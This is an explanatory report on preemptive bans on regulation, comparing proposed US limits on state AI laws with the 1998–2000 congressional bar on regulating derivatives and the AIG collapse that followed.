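# Preemptive Bans on Regulation and Their Consequences for Governing Advanced AI

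## What it means to ban regulation in advance

A preemptive ban on regulation is a law that forbids governments to regulate something whose risks are not yet known. The United States Congress has passed such bans covering private financial contracts, taxes on internet access and the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. Supporters usually argue that early rules would hold back a young industry and that lawmakers can step in later if problems arise. The question is what happens if the technology then develops in ways the legislature did not expect.

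In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1 (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). Narrower proposals have followed, including a House draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

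### Congress, agencies and states

In the United States, the national government and the fifty state governments make law for the same people. Congress, the national legislature, holds only the powers that the Constitution gives it, including power over trade between the states. The states hold a broader power, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government has no such general power, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress's research service. Most of the law on accidents, contracts, insurance and professional licences is therefore state law. Cities and counties add their own rules under authority their state gives them.

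Federal agencies also make rules, within limits set by Congress. Congress creates an agency by statute, assigns it a subject and leaves it to write the detailed rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. Presidents face a similar limit, since an executive order can override state law only if it rests on valid legal authority. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, and that six months later they were increasingly doing so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the privacy group EPIC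 still contended that no president or agency could erase those state laws.

Congress can stop regulation in two ways. It can remove a subject from a federal agency's authority, so that the agency can no longer write rules on it. It can also override state or local law with federal law, which is called preemption. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it. Congress can preempt explicitly, and courts sometimes infer preemption from the structure and purpose of a federal statute.

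"Preemption" is easily confused with a "preemptive" ban. Preemption determines which government's law prevails, whereas a preemptive ban is one made before people understand the risks. Congress preempted state airline laws in 1978, but that ban was not early, because officials had been regulating air travel for decades. In 1998 Congress stopped a federal agency from writing rules on a fast-growing kind of financial contract, a ban that was early but displaced no state law. The House's 2025 AI proposal would have been early and would also have displaced state law.

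In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) draw on a strand of economic theory that favours giving each issue to the most local government that can manage it and bear the full effects of its own policy. States do better where conditions vary from place to place and local officials know them, while a national authority does better where companies sell much the same product everywhere and gain from scale, as in commercial aviation. By that reasoning, Fu and Phillips-Robins would have the national government regulate the building of large AI models and the states regulate many uses of AI, such as screening mortgage applications.

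### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

When Congress regulates, it has to decide what states may add. A federal floor lets states be stricter. For example, the federal statute on electronic payments allows states to give consumers more protection than it provides. A federal ceiling prevents states from going further. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and California lost a set of slaughterhouse rules under it even though, as Adkins and colleagues explain, slaughterhouses could have obeyed both. If Congress removes state rules and writes no federal ones, the result is a ban without replacement, which amounts to a ceiling that permits no state rules.

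A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause does not override. Congress included one in the federal boat safety statute, under which a manufacturer that meets federal standards can still be sued under state law. How much state law a savings clause preserves depends heavily on its exact wording (Duke University, 2022).

A moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing rules for a stated period. A sunset is the date on which a law ends unless the legislature renews it, so by definition a moratorium starts with a sunset.

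The last term, and the most important for AI, is generally applicable law, which applies to AI only as it applies to everything else. A fraud statute, the usual example, covers a swindler whether he uses a chatbot or a telephone. Most proposals to preempt state AI laws are meant to spare such law, but the exception is hard to draft. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1*, the budget bill that carried the 2025 moratorium, the exception covered a requirement under a generally applicable law if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found the passage hard to parse because it nested exceptions inside exceptions, but concluded that its drafters meant to spare technology-neutral law such as civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

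The text itself is less reassuring, because it joined three conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them to qualify for the exception. One was that the law's "primary purpose and effect" be to ease the use of AI or to streamline procedures for adopting it. A consumer protection statute has no such purpose, so a state attorney general would have had to argue either that the drafters did not mean what they wrote, or that a general statute does not regulate AI and so never needed the exception. Either argument might have won, but only after litigation.

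### Four features of a ban

Any ban on regulation can be described by whom it binds, what subject it covers, how long it lasts, and what replaces the rules it forbids.

Who can still regulate depends on whom the ban binds. If Congress binds only the states, federal agencies can still regulate, provided they already have authority over the subject. If it binds a single agency, the states remain free to act. The AI moratorium would have bound every "State or political subdivision thereof", which includes cities. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) asks, for example, what a ten-year federal ban would have done to Portland, Oregon's restrictions on private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public.

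The breadth of the subject matters as much. The airline act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. It did not touch state law on lost luggage, airport zoning or the licensing of pilots, and Bullock observes that a ban on all state regulation of airplanes would have been out of the question. The AI moratorium was that broad. It covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems". The U.S. House of Representatives defined the last of these to include any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A lender's credit score fits that definition even if it involves nothing most people would call AI.

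A ban's scope also depends on its verbs. The airline act forbids states to "enact or enforce" the laws it covers. The AI moratorium would have forbidden them only to "enforce" the laws it covered, so legislatures could have kept passing AI laws, but states could not have enforced them until the ten years ended.

A legislature can extend a temporary ban or make it permanent. Congress enacted the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 as a three-year moratorium, extended it eight times, once for 11 days, and made its main ban permanent in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. Although the ban is now permanent, the operative section of the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) still has the heading "Moratorium". A legislature can also tie the end of a ban to an event. Under the spaceflight act of 2004, federal regulators could not yet issue most safety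 rules for passengers, but they could act on a design or practice that had already led to a death, a serious injury or a close call.

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress preempts state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. That rule may be strict or weak. When food companies complained around 1990 that states were each devising their own nutrition labels, Congress wrote demanding national rules that states could enforce but not change. After Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress overrode the state with a far milder federal standard. The newer AI drafts also include replacement rules. The House draft of June 2026 would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and a Senate draft would override state law, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in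 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Six cases show how far the four features can vary. The two derivatives laws concern contracts that the parties make privately instead of trading on an exchange. The value of these contracts depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the agency in the 1998 case, oversees futures markets. The spaceflight law concerns private companies that carry paying passengers.

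| Law | Whom it binds | Subject | Duration | What takes the rules' place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline Deregulation Act, 1978 | States and localities | Airline prices, routes and services | No end date | Competition; Congress also cut back federal control |
| Derivatives freeze, 1998 | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission | New rules on privately agreed derivatives | About five months | Nothing, pending a study |
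| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | States and localities | Taxes on internet access; multiple or discriminatory taxes on online trade | Three years at first; ban on access taxes permanent since 2016 | Nothing, but a commission to study the subject |
| Commodity Futures Modernization Act, 2000 | Federal market regulators and, in part, states | Most privately agreed derivatives between large parties | No end date | Little beyond bank supervision and some fraud law |
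| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, 2004 | The Federal Aviation Administration | Safety rules for people aboard, with an exception after accidents | Eight years at first; Congress has extended it | Passengers' informed consent |
| House AI moratorium, 2025 (not enacted) | States and localities | Laws regulating AI and automated decisions | Ten years | Nothing |

Both 1998 bans became law as parts of the same large spending act. The House also put its AI moratorium in a budget bill, and in November 2025 some Republicans tried to add AI preemption to the annual defence bill. Such bills mostly concern other matters, so it is harder to tell from the votes what Congress as a whole believed about the risks.

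### Deciding against rules and postponing them

The table sorts bans by their wording, but legislatures can have quite different reasons for passing bans with nearly the same text.

A ban on regulation can rest on a judgment that no government should regulate the subject, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 clearly shows. After long experience with state and federal control of fares and routes, Congress concluded that competition would serve passengers better. It removed much of the federal control and barred the states from replacing it with their own. People may dispute that judgment, but Congress made it about an industry and a kind of regulation it already knew.

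The other is a promise of national rules. The legislature accepts that the subject needs rules, says that the national government should write them, and stops everyone else in the meantime. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the AI moratorium on this ground at a committee session in May 2025. "No one believes that AI should be unregulated," Obernolte said, as the Kiowa County Press reported, adding that the job belonged to Congress, not the states. But the section of the bill that contained the moratorium set no deadline for federal rules and created no body to propose them. It gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems, banned enforcement of state law for ten years and defined its terms. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and the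 Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, which pairs a shorter ban with federal duties. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The reason for a ban can change over time. Bullock groups the Internet Tax Freedom Act with the airline act, as a considered choice that neither states nor Washington should regulate a narrow and well-understood area. That description fits the current act better than the original. A House committee's version, the *Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1998), combined a three-year ban with an advisory commission and a procedure for quickly considering legislative recommendations, which suggests that the committee meant to return to the question. The ban on regulating derivatives changed faster, from a freeze of a few months to an open-ended exemption two years later. Two cases are a small sample,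 but in both Congress turned a pause into settled policy.

Serious arguments support postponing state regulation. Rules that arrive too early can lock an industry into bad habits, and Bullock, who opposed the 2025 moratorium, concedes that this strengthens the case for acting early to restrain the states. Polarisation also makes it harder for Congress to correct state laws one at a time, as it did for much of the twentieth century. Bullock replies that nobody can draw the right boundary between state and federal authority so soon. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve customers only a few miles away, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935, after alternating current had made long-distance supply possible. If Congress had reserved all regulation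 of electricity for the federal government in 1890, federal officials would have been responsible even for local matters such as licensing electricians.

Most of the hard questions about banning regulation in advance arise when a legislature postpones rules rather than rejecting them. A legislature that rejects rules can defend its choice by showing that competition or some other check deals with the problem. One that postpones them must also show that the promised rules will come and that, until then, harm can still be detected and someone held responsible for it.

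## How Congress barred the regulation of derivatives, 1998 to 2000

In October 1998 Congress postponed new rules on privately negotiated derivatives, and in December 2000 it barred most such rules. Supporters defended both laws mainly as a way to remove doubt about whether the contracts were legal. That doubt was real and came from the way the contracts work.

### Why a court might have voided a swap

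A swap is an agreement to exchange payments over time. Suppose a company owes $10 million at an interest rate that moves with the market, and its managers fear that rates will rise. The company agrees to pay a dealer a fixed 6 percent a year on $10 million, and the dealer agrees to pay the company the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate rises to 8 percent, the company owes its lender $800,000 a year and receives $800,000 from the dealer, so its net cost is the $600,000 it pays the dealer. If the rate falls to 4 percent, the company's net cost is still $600,000, and it would have done better without the swap. The company and the dealer never exchange the $10 million, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate the payments.

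A credit default swap covers the risk that a borrower will not repay. A bank that has lent $10 million to an airline might pay another firm $100,000 a year for five years. If the airline defaults and the loan is then worth only $4 million, the other firm pays the bank the missing $6 million. If the airline repays, the other firm keeps the fees. This is much like insurance, except that the buyer need not have lent the airline anything. A buyer who has made no loan is betting that the airline will default.

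Swaps were legally vulnerable because they resembled futures. A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today, and the Commodity Exchange Act generally required such contracts to trade on an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Swaps and futures serve the same economic purpose, as Jickling (2003) explains in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a background paper for Congress. A company that used a swap to hedge floating-rate debt, for example, could have protected itself almost as well by selling interest-rate futures. A judge might therefore have ruled that the swap was an off-exchange futures contract, and so illegal and unenforceable. The statute also let private parties sue, which gave a company that had lost money on a swap a reason to go to court.

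State law was a second danger, because states had long prohibited gambling and "bucket shops", businesses where customers bet on price movements without anyone buying or selling the underlying goods. A contract settled wholly in cash, with payments based on a sum that never changed hands, could look like a wager.

### Exemption without an answer, 1974 to 1993

The 1974 law that created the CFTC also created much of the confusion. It gave the new agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures, which shut out other federal agencies and the states in all but a few circumstances. It also widened the definition of "commodity" from a list of specific products to almost anything that could be the subject of a futures contract. But it left "futures contract" undefined, as John D. Hawke Jr., the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, later complained to a House committee. Interest rates now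 counted as a commodity, and nobody could say for certain which private deals on interest rates were futures. The Treasury secured an exclusion for private trading in foreign currency and government securities, two markets it cared about.

Banks and securities firms built the swaps market in the 1980s, and the CFTC did not assert jurisdiction over it. In July 1989 the agency published a policy statement that most swaps were "not appropriately regulated" as futures or options. To qualify, parties had to tailor the terms individually, use the swap in connection with their line of business and refrain from marketing it to the public. They also could not use a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and pays if one of them fails. The statement reassured market participants, but it carried less legal force than a formal interpretation of the statute. A later chair could have abandoned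 it, and private parties could still sue.

In the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, Congress empowered the CFTC to exempt contracts from most of the Commodity Exchange Act. It also overrode state gaming and bucket-shop laws for exempted contracts. Congress deliberately let the agency exempt a swap without deciding whether it was a futures contract.

The CFTC used the new power in January 1993 to exempt swaps between financial institutions, governments, companies that met size tests, and individuals with more than $10 million in assets. The parties could not standardise the main economic terms or trade on anything like an exchange, and each side's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal. The bans on fraud and manipulation stayed in force, and in December 1994 the CFTC issued an order against an affiliate of Bankers Trust, a New York bank, over fraud in selling swaps.

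Swaps on a single company's shares or bonds still had a weaker legal footing than swaps on interest rates. Under a 1982 settlement between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds, the law prohibited futures on most individual securities, and Congress had given the CFTC no power to waive that prohibition. If a court ruled that such a swap was a futures contract, the swap would be illegal. Some credit default swaps carried the same risk.

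### The concept release of May 1998

In 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, decided to re-examine the 1993 exemption. On May 7 it approved a concept release, a document in which an agency asks for comment before deciding whether to propose any rule. By then some swaps had become standardised, firms were proposing clearing houses, and less experienced users had entered the market, several of whom had lost heavily. Congress's auditors had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, 58 percent of which reportedly raised concerns about dealers' sales practices.

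In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), the CFTC asked whether it should relax the conditions that kept swaps away from clearing houses and electronic trading. It also asked whether dealers should have to register, hold a minimum of capital, keep records or report their trades, and whether an industry body could supervise them instead. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that the existing exemptions remained in effect, and that any restrictions it added would follow another round of public comment and apply only to new contracts.

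Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt responded within hours with a joint statement that expressed "grave concerns" and seriously questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction (Treasury Department, 1998). On June 5 they sent Congress a draft law.

Hawke gave the fullest account of their reasons that summer. An agency can regulate only what its statute covers, so by asking how to regulate swaps, the CFTC seemed to imply that many of them were futures. If they were, swaps on individual securities had been illegal all along. On this argument, asking the questions did harm regardless of the answers. Hawke added that fear of new rules would push business abroad, since a bank can sign a swap in London as easily as in New York. He reported that some firms were already moving, that a software company serving the market had chosen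 Britain, and that dealers had begun to pull back from selling tailored contracts to large agricultural companies. He also quoted the swap dealers' trade association, which said that CFTC moves a decade earlier had sent large parts of American swap activity offshore. He argued, too, that Congress should decide on a change of this size.

Born answered before the House banking committee on July 24, 1998. In her *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), she said that her staff had looked for signs of market disruption and found none, and that nobody had supplied any evidence of it. She also cited her opponents' own letters in her defense. In 1994 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, had told Congress that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions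 and attach new conditions. In March 1998, eight weeks before the release, Rubin had written on the group's behalf that each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role".

Born had the stronger case on the facts. Hawke relied on what market participants had told the Treasury, and they had reason to oppose new rules. His legal argument was stronger than his evidence, because the legal status of swaps on individual securities was uncertain whether or not anyone could measure the effects. But that uncertainty called for a narrow remedy, and the Treasury's own draft included a separate provision under which qualifying swaps would not violate the prohibition on futures in individual securities. Congress could have passed that provision alone. The ban on new rules offered dealers a different kind of certainty, that the terms of their business would not change while Congress considered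 the matter.

### The freeze

The Treasury Department's *Section-by-Section Analysis* described the draft as maintaining "the status quo" during a one-year study. The draft barred the CFTC from issuing any rule, order or policy statement "restricting or regulating" swaps that qualified for exemption. But the Treasury did not intend to stop the agency from confirming that an exemption applied, or from "expanding the scope" of the contracts that could rely on one. If the study was meant to settle whether the market needed more rules or fewer, the draft allowed the CFTC to move only towards fewer in the meantime.

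The moratorium also bound only the CFTC. Its chair, Brooksley Born, pointed out that the SEC and the Treasury's Office of Thrift Supervision could proceed with rules they had already proposed. The SEC did so, publishing its new rules for derivatives dealers in the Federal Register on November 3, 1998.

The version of the freeze before the House banking committee was harsher because the CFTC would have needed the Treasury Secretary's approval even to propose a restriction. Born objected that this would end the agency's independence and might stop it from punishing fraud in swaps. She warned that in a crisis "the Commission's hands would be tied", and no other federal regulator could step in for the contracts it covered because its jurisdiction was exclusive. On July 30 she told a Senate committee that Greenspan had testified the week before that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next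 significant downturn. Greenspan had said the same of losses on other risky assets, so his remark shows that he expected losses, but not that he thought rules would prevent them.

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions, nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main creditors to rescue it. On September 30 the chairmen of the two congressional agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked Rubin for a study by the Working Group. One of them, Senator Richard Lugar, later explained at a U.S. Senate hearing that the request followed the financial turmoil, and that the concept release had raised the prospect of the CFTC regulating the market on its own. The rescue strengthened the case for learning more about these contracts, and the chairmen's request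 reflected that, but Congress also stopped the CFTC, the only agency that had begun asking about them.

The freeze became law on October 21, 1998, as section 760 of the *Omnibus Consolidated and Emergency Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1999* (1998). It appears among the agricultural provisions, directly after a clause making Vineland, New Jersey, eligible for rural housing programmes. The House approved the whole package by 333 to 95 and the Senate by 65 to 29, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

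Congress wrote a milder freeze than the Treasury had drafted. For a "restraint period" ending no later than March 30, 1999, the CFTC could not propose or issue any rule, interpretation or policy statement that "restricts or regulates" qualifying swaps. It could still act on requests for new exemptions, so the freeze still blocked new restrictions but not new exemptions. But Congress met Born's most serious objections by letting the agency enforce existing law and respond to a market emergency, and it did not require Treasury approval. Congress also kept the legal status of existing swaps as it had been before 1998 and declared that the concept release did not change it. An earlier House bill with much the same wording would have made the freeze six months longer.

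The CFTC twice extended the deadline for public comments on Born's questions, finally to October 13. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a reply from Wall Street's trade body, is dated that day. Eight days later, the CFTC lost the power to propose any restriction based on the comments.

### The Working Group's report and the case for exclusion

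The study arrived on November 9, 1999, more than seven months after the freeze had lapsed. By then Lawrence Summers had succeeded Rubin at the Treasury and William Rainer had succeeded Born. The group's recommendations, published as *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), were unanimous. Two weeks earlier, John Williams (1999) of the White House Council of Economic Advisers had noted in an internal memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, that the agencies had resolved or "smoothed over" nearly all their differences.

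The Working Group's main proposal was to exclude swaps between large, experienced parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. An agency can change the conditions of an exemption it has granted or withdraw it, but it cannot reconsider an exclusion made by Congress. The group also wanted to exclude electronic trading systems on which large parties dealt for their own accounts, to permit federally supervised clearing houses for swaps, and to protect excluded swaps from state gambling and bucket-shop laws. A party would no longer be able to escape a losing contract merely because someone had failed to meet a condition of an exemption. The group wanted more regulation in one area, proposing that the CFTC gain clear authority over bucket shops that sold foreign-currency contracts to the public.

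Supporters had a serious argument, partly about safety. The contracts outstanding at the end of 1998 had a notional amount of about $80 trillion. If a court voided a common type of swap during a market slump, everyone losing money on similar contracts would have a reason to stop paying, and banks would lose payments they had counted on. Legal doubt also kept firms from using clearing houses, which pool the risk that a trading partner will fail. The 1993 exemption did not cover cleared swaps, so firms that used a clearing house could lose their legal protection. Clearer law would let the swaps market adopt clearing, which futures exchanges had relied on for decades.

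Regulation could also have pushed the swaps business to London. A swap needs only two parties and a set of documents, and large banks already had offices in both New York and London. The Foreign Exchange Committee's *Recommendations for Reform of the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a letter from currency-market participants to a House subcommittee chairman, described reform as "critical" to competition at home and abroad. American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reported the fear that CFTC supervision would drive the business to unregulated places overseas, where American officials would have been unable to monitor it.

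The Working Group saw little need to apply futures law to swaps, largely because of who traded them. Futures law protects small customers, prevents manipulation and safeguards prices that other people rely on. Swap users were mostly institutions that could look after themselves. Most swaps paid out in cash according to interest rates or currencies, whose markets were too large for anyone to manipulate easily, and few outsiders based their own prices on swap prices. Most dealers belonged to groups that already had some federal supervision. The Working Group therefore found "no compelling evidence of problems" with two-party swaps that would justify regulating them under the Commodity Exchange Act. It also thought it unwise to design a regulatory scheme for trading systems still in their early stages.

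This reasoning deals well with customer protection but less well with the stability of the financial system. A skilled treasurer can judge whether a dealer looks sound today, but cannot see how many similar promises the dealer has made to everyone else. The Working Group relied mainly on firms checking one another's credit to limit that risk. It recognised that securities and futures firms often ran their swaps business through largely unregulated affiliates, and it repeated an earlier request for power to collect more information about them. Greenspan declined to endorse that request, though he deferred to the other regulators. A few dealers belonged to insurance, finance or energy companies and had no banking or securities regulator. Because their share of the market was small, the group proposed only to keep watching them. One insurer, AIG, would be at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The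 group barely discussed credit derivatives; its breakdown of the market covered interest rates, currencies, shares and physical commodities.

The members wrote that excluding electronic trading systems was not a finding that regulation "may never be appropriate", and they named the CFTC as a possible regulator if the need arose. But under their proposal, the agency could take on that role only if Congress passed another law.

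### The act of December 2000

Accounts of the Commodity Futures Modernization Act differ over its date because Congress considered it in several steps. The House passed an earlier bill of the same name, H.R. 4541, on October 19, 2000, but the Senate never voted on it. Negotiators rewrote the text, and sponsors introduced the new version, H.R. 5660, on December 14. The next day both chambers passed a consolidated spending bill that incorporated it, the House by 292 to 60 and the Senate without a recorded vote. President Bill Clinton signed the package on December 21, 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, the act was the last of that Congress and "codified the unregulated status" of certain derivatives.

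Much of the act followed the Working Group's recommendations. It excluded financial swaps between large parties from the Commodity Exchange Act and allowed regulated clearing houses to handle them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000) defined "excluded commodity" to include a "credit risk or measure", which clearly covered credit default swaps.

In several places Congress went further than the Working Group, which had largely confined its proposals to the Commodity Exchange Act. Congress also limited the SEC by declaring that swaps between large parties were not securities. *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation*, a lawyers' memorandum written soon afterwards, notes that specific prohibitions on fraud, manipulation and insider trading still applied to swaps based on securities. However, the act barred the SEC from requiring reports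 or records as a precaution against those abuses, so the SEC could not demand routine information that might reveal them.

Congress also departed from the Working Group's advice on energy and metals. The group had unanimously advised against excluding contracts on physical commodities in limited supply, because traders had tried to corner such markets before. It wanted the CFTC to decide case by case whether an exemption served the public interest. Congress instead created a category called "exempt commodities" for those that were neither financial nor agricultural. It freed most private contracts in these commodities between large parties from most of the statute, but kept some fraud and manipulation rules.

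The act was also looser about which individuals qualified. The Working Group had suggested considering whether to exclude people with less than $25 million in investments. Congress included anyone with more than $10 million in total assets, the threshold in the 1993 exemption, and lowered the threshold to $5 million for people managing a risk of their own. In a separate title on bank products, it added protection for swaps offered by banks, "including a credit or equity swap".

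Section 117 of the statute displaces any state or local law that "prohibits or regulates gaming or the operation of bucket shops", so a state could no longer treat an excluded swap as an illegal bet, and a losing party could not use such a law to avoid paying. It exempts "antifraud provisions of general applicability", so a state could still prosecute a dealer who lied. The clause did not mention insurance law, even though a credit default swap resembles insurance more than gambling.

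Congress had already overridden state gaming and bucket-shop laws in 1992, but only for contracts that the CFTC exempted. That protection depended on meeting the agency's conditions, and Born warned in 1998 that a swap that did not meet them might be illegal under state law. The act of 2000 kept the override for exempted contracts and extended it to contracts that Congress itself excluded. For excluded swaps, the override applied without any decision by the CFTC, so the agency could no longer attach conditions to it.

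## What followed in the derivatives market, and how much the ban explains

The over-the-counter derivatives market, which Congress freed from regulation in 2000, grew about sevenfold from $88 trillion at the end of 1999 to $615 trillion at the end of 2009, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Credit default swaps grew faster, from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007. In September 2008 American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold such swaps, ran out of cash, and the federal government rescued it. Critics of the 2000 act often say that its ban on regulation caused the crisis, but the order of events alone does not show how much the ban contributed.

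### What the growth figures measure

All four figures are notional amounts, so $615 trillion was not the amount that parties owed each other. The totals also include contracts that cancel out. A dealer who buys protection on $10 million of debt from one firm and sells the same protection to another adds $20 million to the count but takes on little risk, as long as both firms pay.

Gross market value, roughly what it would cost to replace every contract at current prices, is a better guide to the money at stake than the notional total. It was about $21.6 trillion at the end of 2009, or 3.5 percent of the notional total. Nearly three quarters of the notional total was in interest-rate contracts, which played little part in the losses of 2008.

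Swaps had also been growing quickly before Congress acted. The dealers' trade association counted less than $1 trillion of interest-rate and currency swaps in 1987 and about $29 trillion in 1997. The market grew more than thirtyfold, though from a small base, in the decade before the CFTC asked its questions in 1998. The ban is more likely to have affected credit default swaps, because the act settled legal doubts about some of them. But the Bank for International Settlements began counting these swaps regularly only at the end of 2004, so no good official series covers the periods both before and after the act.

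Market totals were almost no help in locating the danger. AIG had sold protection on about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities, which was less than 0.2 percent of the credit default swap market at the end of 2007. Officials would have needed to know how much protection each firm had sold, what it covered, and what money the firm had to back it.

### How AIG's swaps failed

State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies and required them to hold reserves for expected claims, plus extra capital in case claims were higher. AIG sold its swaps through a separate unit, AIG Financial Products, which was not an insurance company and held no such reserves. Customers trusted the unit because its parent guaranteed its promises and, until 2005, had the highest possible credit rating.

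Banks bought protection from the unit on the safest layers of securities built from mortgages. Investors in those layers were first in line for homeowners' payments, so they would lose money only if a great many of the loans failed. AIG's models put the chance of that close to zero, and the unit collected its fees without setting money aside. European banks also bought AIG's protection on other kinds of loans, partly because doing so let them hold less capital under bank rules, although AIG added none to make up the difference.

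Many of AIG's contracts required it to post collateral, meaning cash handed over as security, if the protected securities fell in price or a rating agency downgraded AIG. The company could therefore owe cash before any mortgages defaulted. House prices began to fall in 2006. By the summer of 2007 investors doubted the mortgage securities, and Goldman Sachs and other buyers of protection began to demand collateral. On September 15, 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered billions of dollars in further demands. Lenders had already begun refusing to renew AIG's short-term loans the previous Thursday. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the company $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80 percent. The government's commitments to AIG later passed $180 billion, although it eventually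 got back more than it had put in.

An invented example shows what a reserve requirement would have changed. Suppose a firm sells five years of protection on a $100 million mortgage security for $200,000 a year. In one case, no regulator requires a reserve, and the firm must post collateral whenever the security's price falls. In the other, an insurance regulator requires a $4 million reserve, and the firm pays only as losses on the mortgages occur. The firm's shareholders expect a 10 percent annual return on the reserve, but the firm must keep it in safe bonds that earn 4 percent. The reserve therefore costs 6 percent of $4 million, or $240,000 a year.

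| Illustrative contract | Swap with no reserve | Insurance with a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside at the start | Nothing | $4 million |
| Yearly result before any claim | Gain of $200,000 | Loss of $40,000 |
| Cash due if the security's price falls 30 percent | $30 million at once | Nothing yet |
| Final cost if the mortgages lose $10 million | $10 million, after the buyer returns the rest of the collateral | $10 million, with $4 million already on hand |

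The reserve covers less than half of the final loss, so it does not by itself make the seller safe. It mainly affects the firm's decision about whether to sell. At a fee of $200,000 the insured version loses money, so the firm has to charge more or sell less. The collateral term affects how quickly the firm gets into trouble. A firm with 790 of the unreserved contracts, totaling $79 billion, would suddenly have to find $23.7 billion, even if the mortgages eventually lost only a third of that.

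### New York's opinion and its 2008 plan

In June 2000, six months before Congress passed the act, New York's insurance department, the most important insurance regulator for this business, decided that credit default swaps were not insurance. Eric Dinallo, who ran the department during the crisis, discussed that decision in 2010 with staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis. The record of the interview, by Noonan (2010), in *Memorandum for the Record*, is a paraphrase, not a transcript. The department reasoned that a swap fell outside insurance law as long as the contract did not make payment depend on the buyer suffering an actual loss, so dealers could stay outside that law by leaving out this condition.

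The state did regulate bond insurance, which closely resembles these swaps. Since the 1980s a special statute had covered bond insurers, known as monolines, which guarantee payments on bonds and must hold capital against those guarantees. Some monolines entered the swaps market indirectly by insuring a shell company that then sold the swaps. The department accepted this arrangement because it knew that the insurer's capital ultimately backed the swaps. Dinallo regarded AIG Financial Products as much the same kind of business, but without the capital.

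In September 2008, within days of the AIG rescue, New York announced that it would regulate some credit default swaps as insurance from January 2009. The plan applied to "covered" swaps, Dinallo's term for those whose buyers had an interest in the underlying debt, but not to "naked" swaps, whose buyers had none. Whether a swap counted as insurance would have depended on the buyer's position, rather than on the wording of the contract, as in the 2000 opinion. Dinallo had included a way out in case the federal government stepped in, and he told the commission's staff that he wanted to push Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, to act. The state suspended the plan that November, while federal officials worked on central clearing for these swaps.

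According to Noonan, Dinallo was firm that the 2000 act had not displaced state insurance law, and the act's preemption clause supports him because it does not mention insurance. New York could have reversed its opinion at any time in the eight years before AIG collapsed. That opinion, more than Congress, therefore explains why the state did not act on covered swaps.

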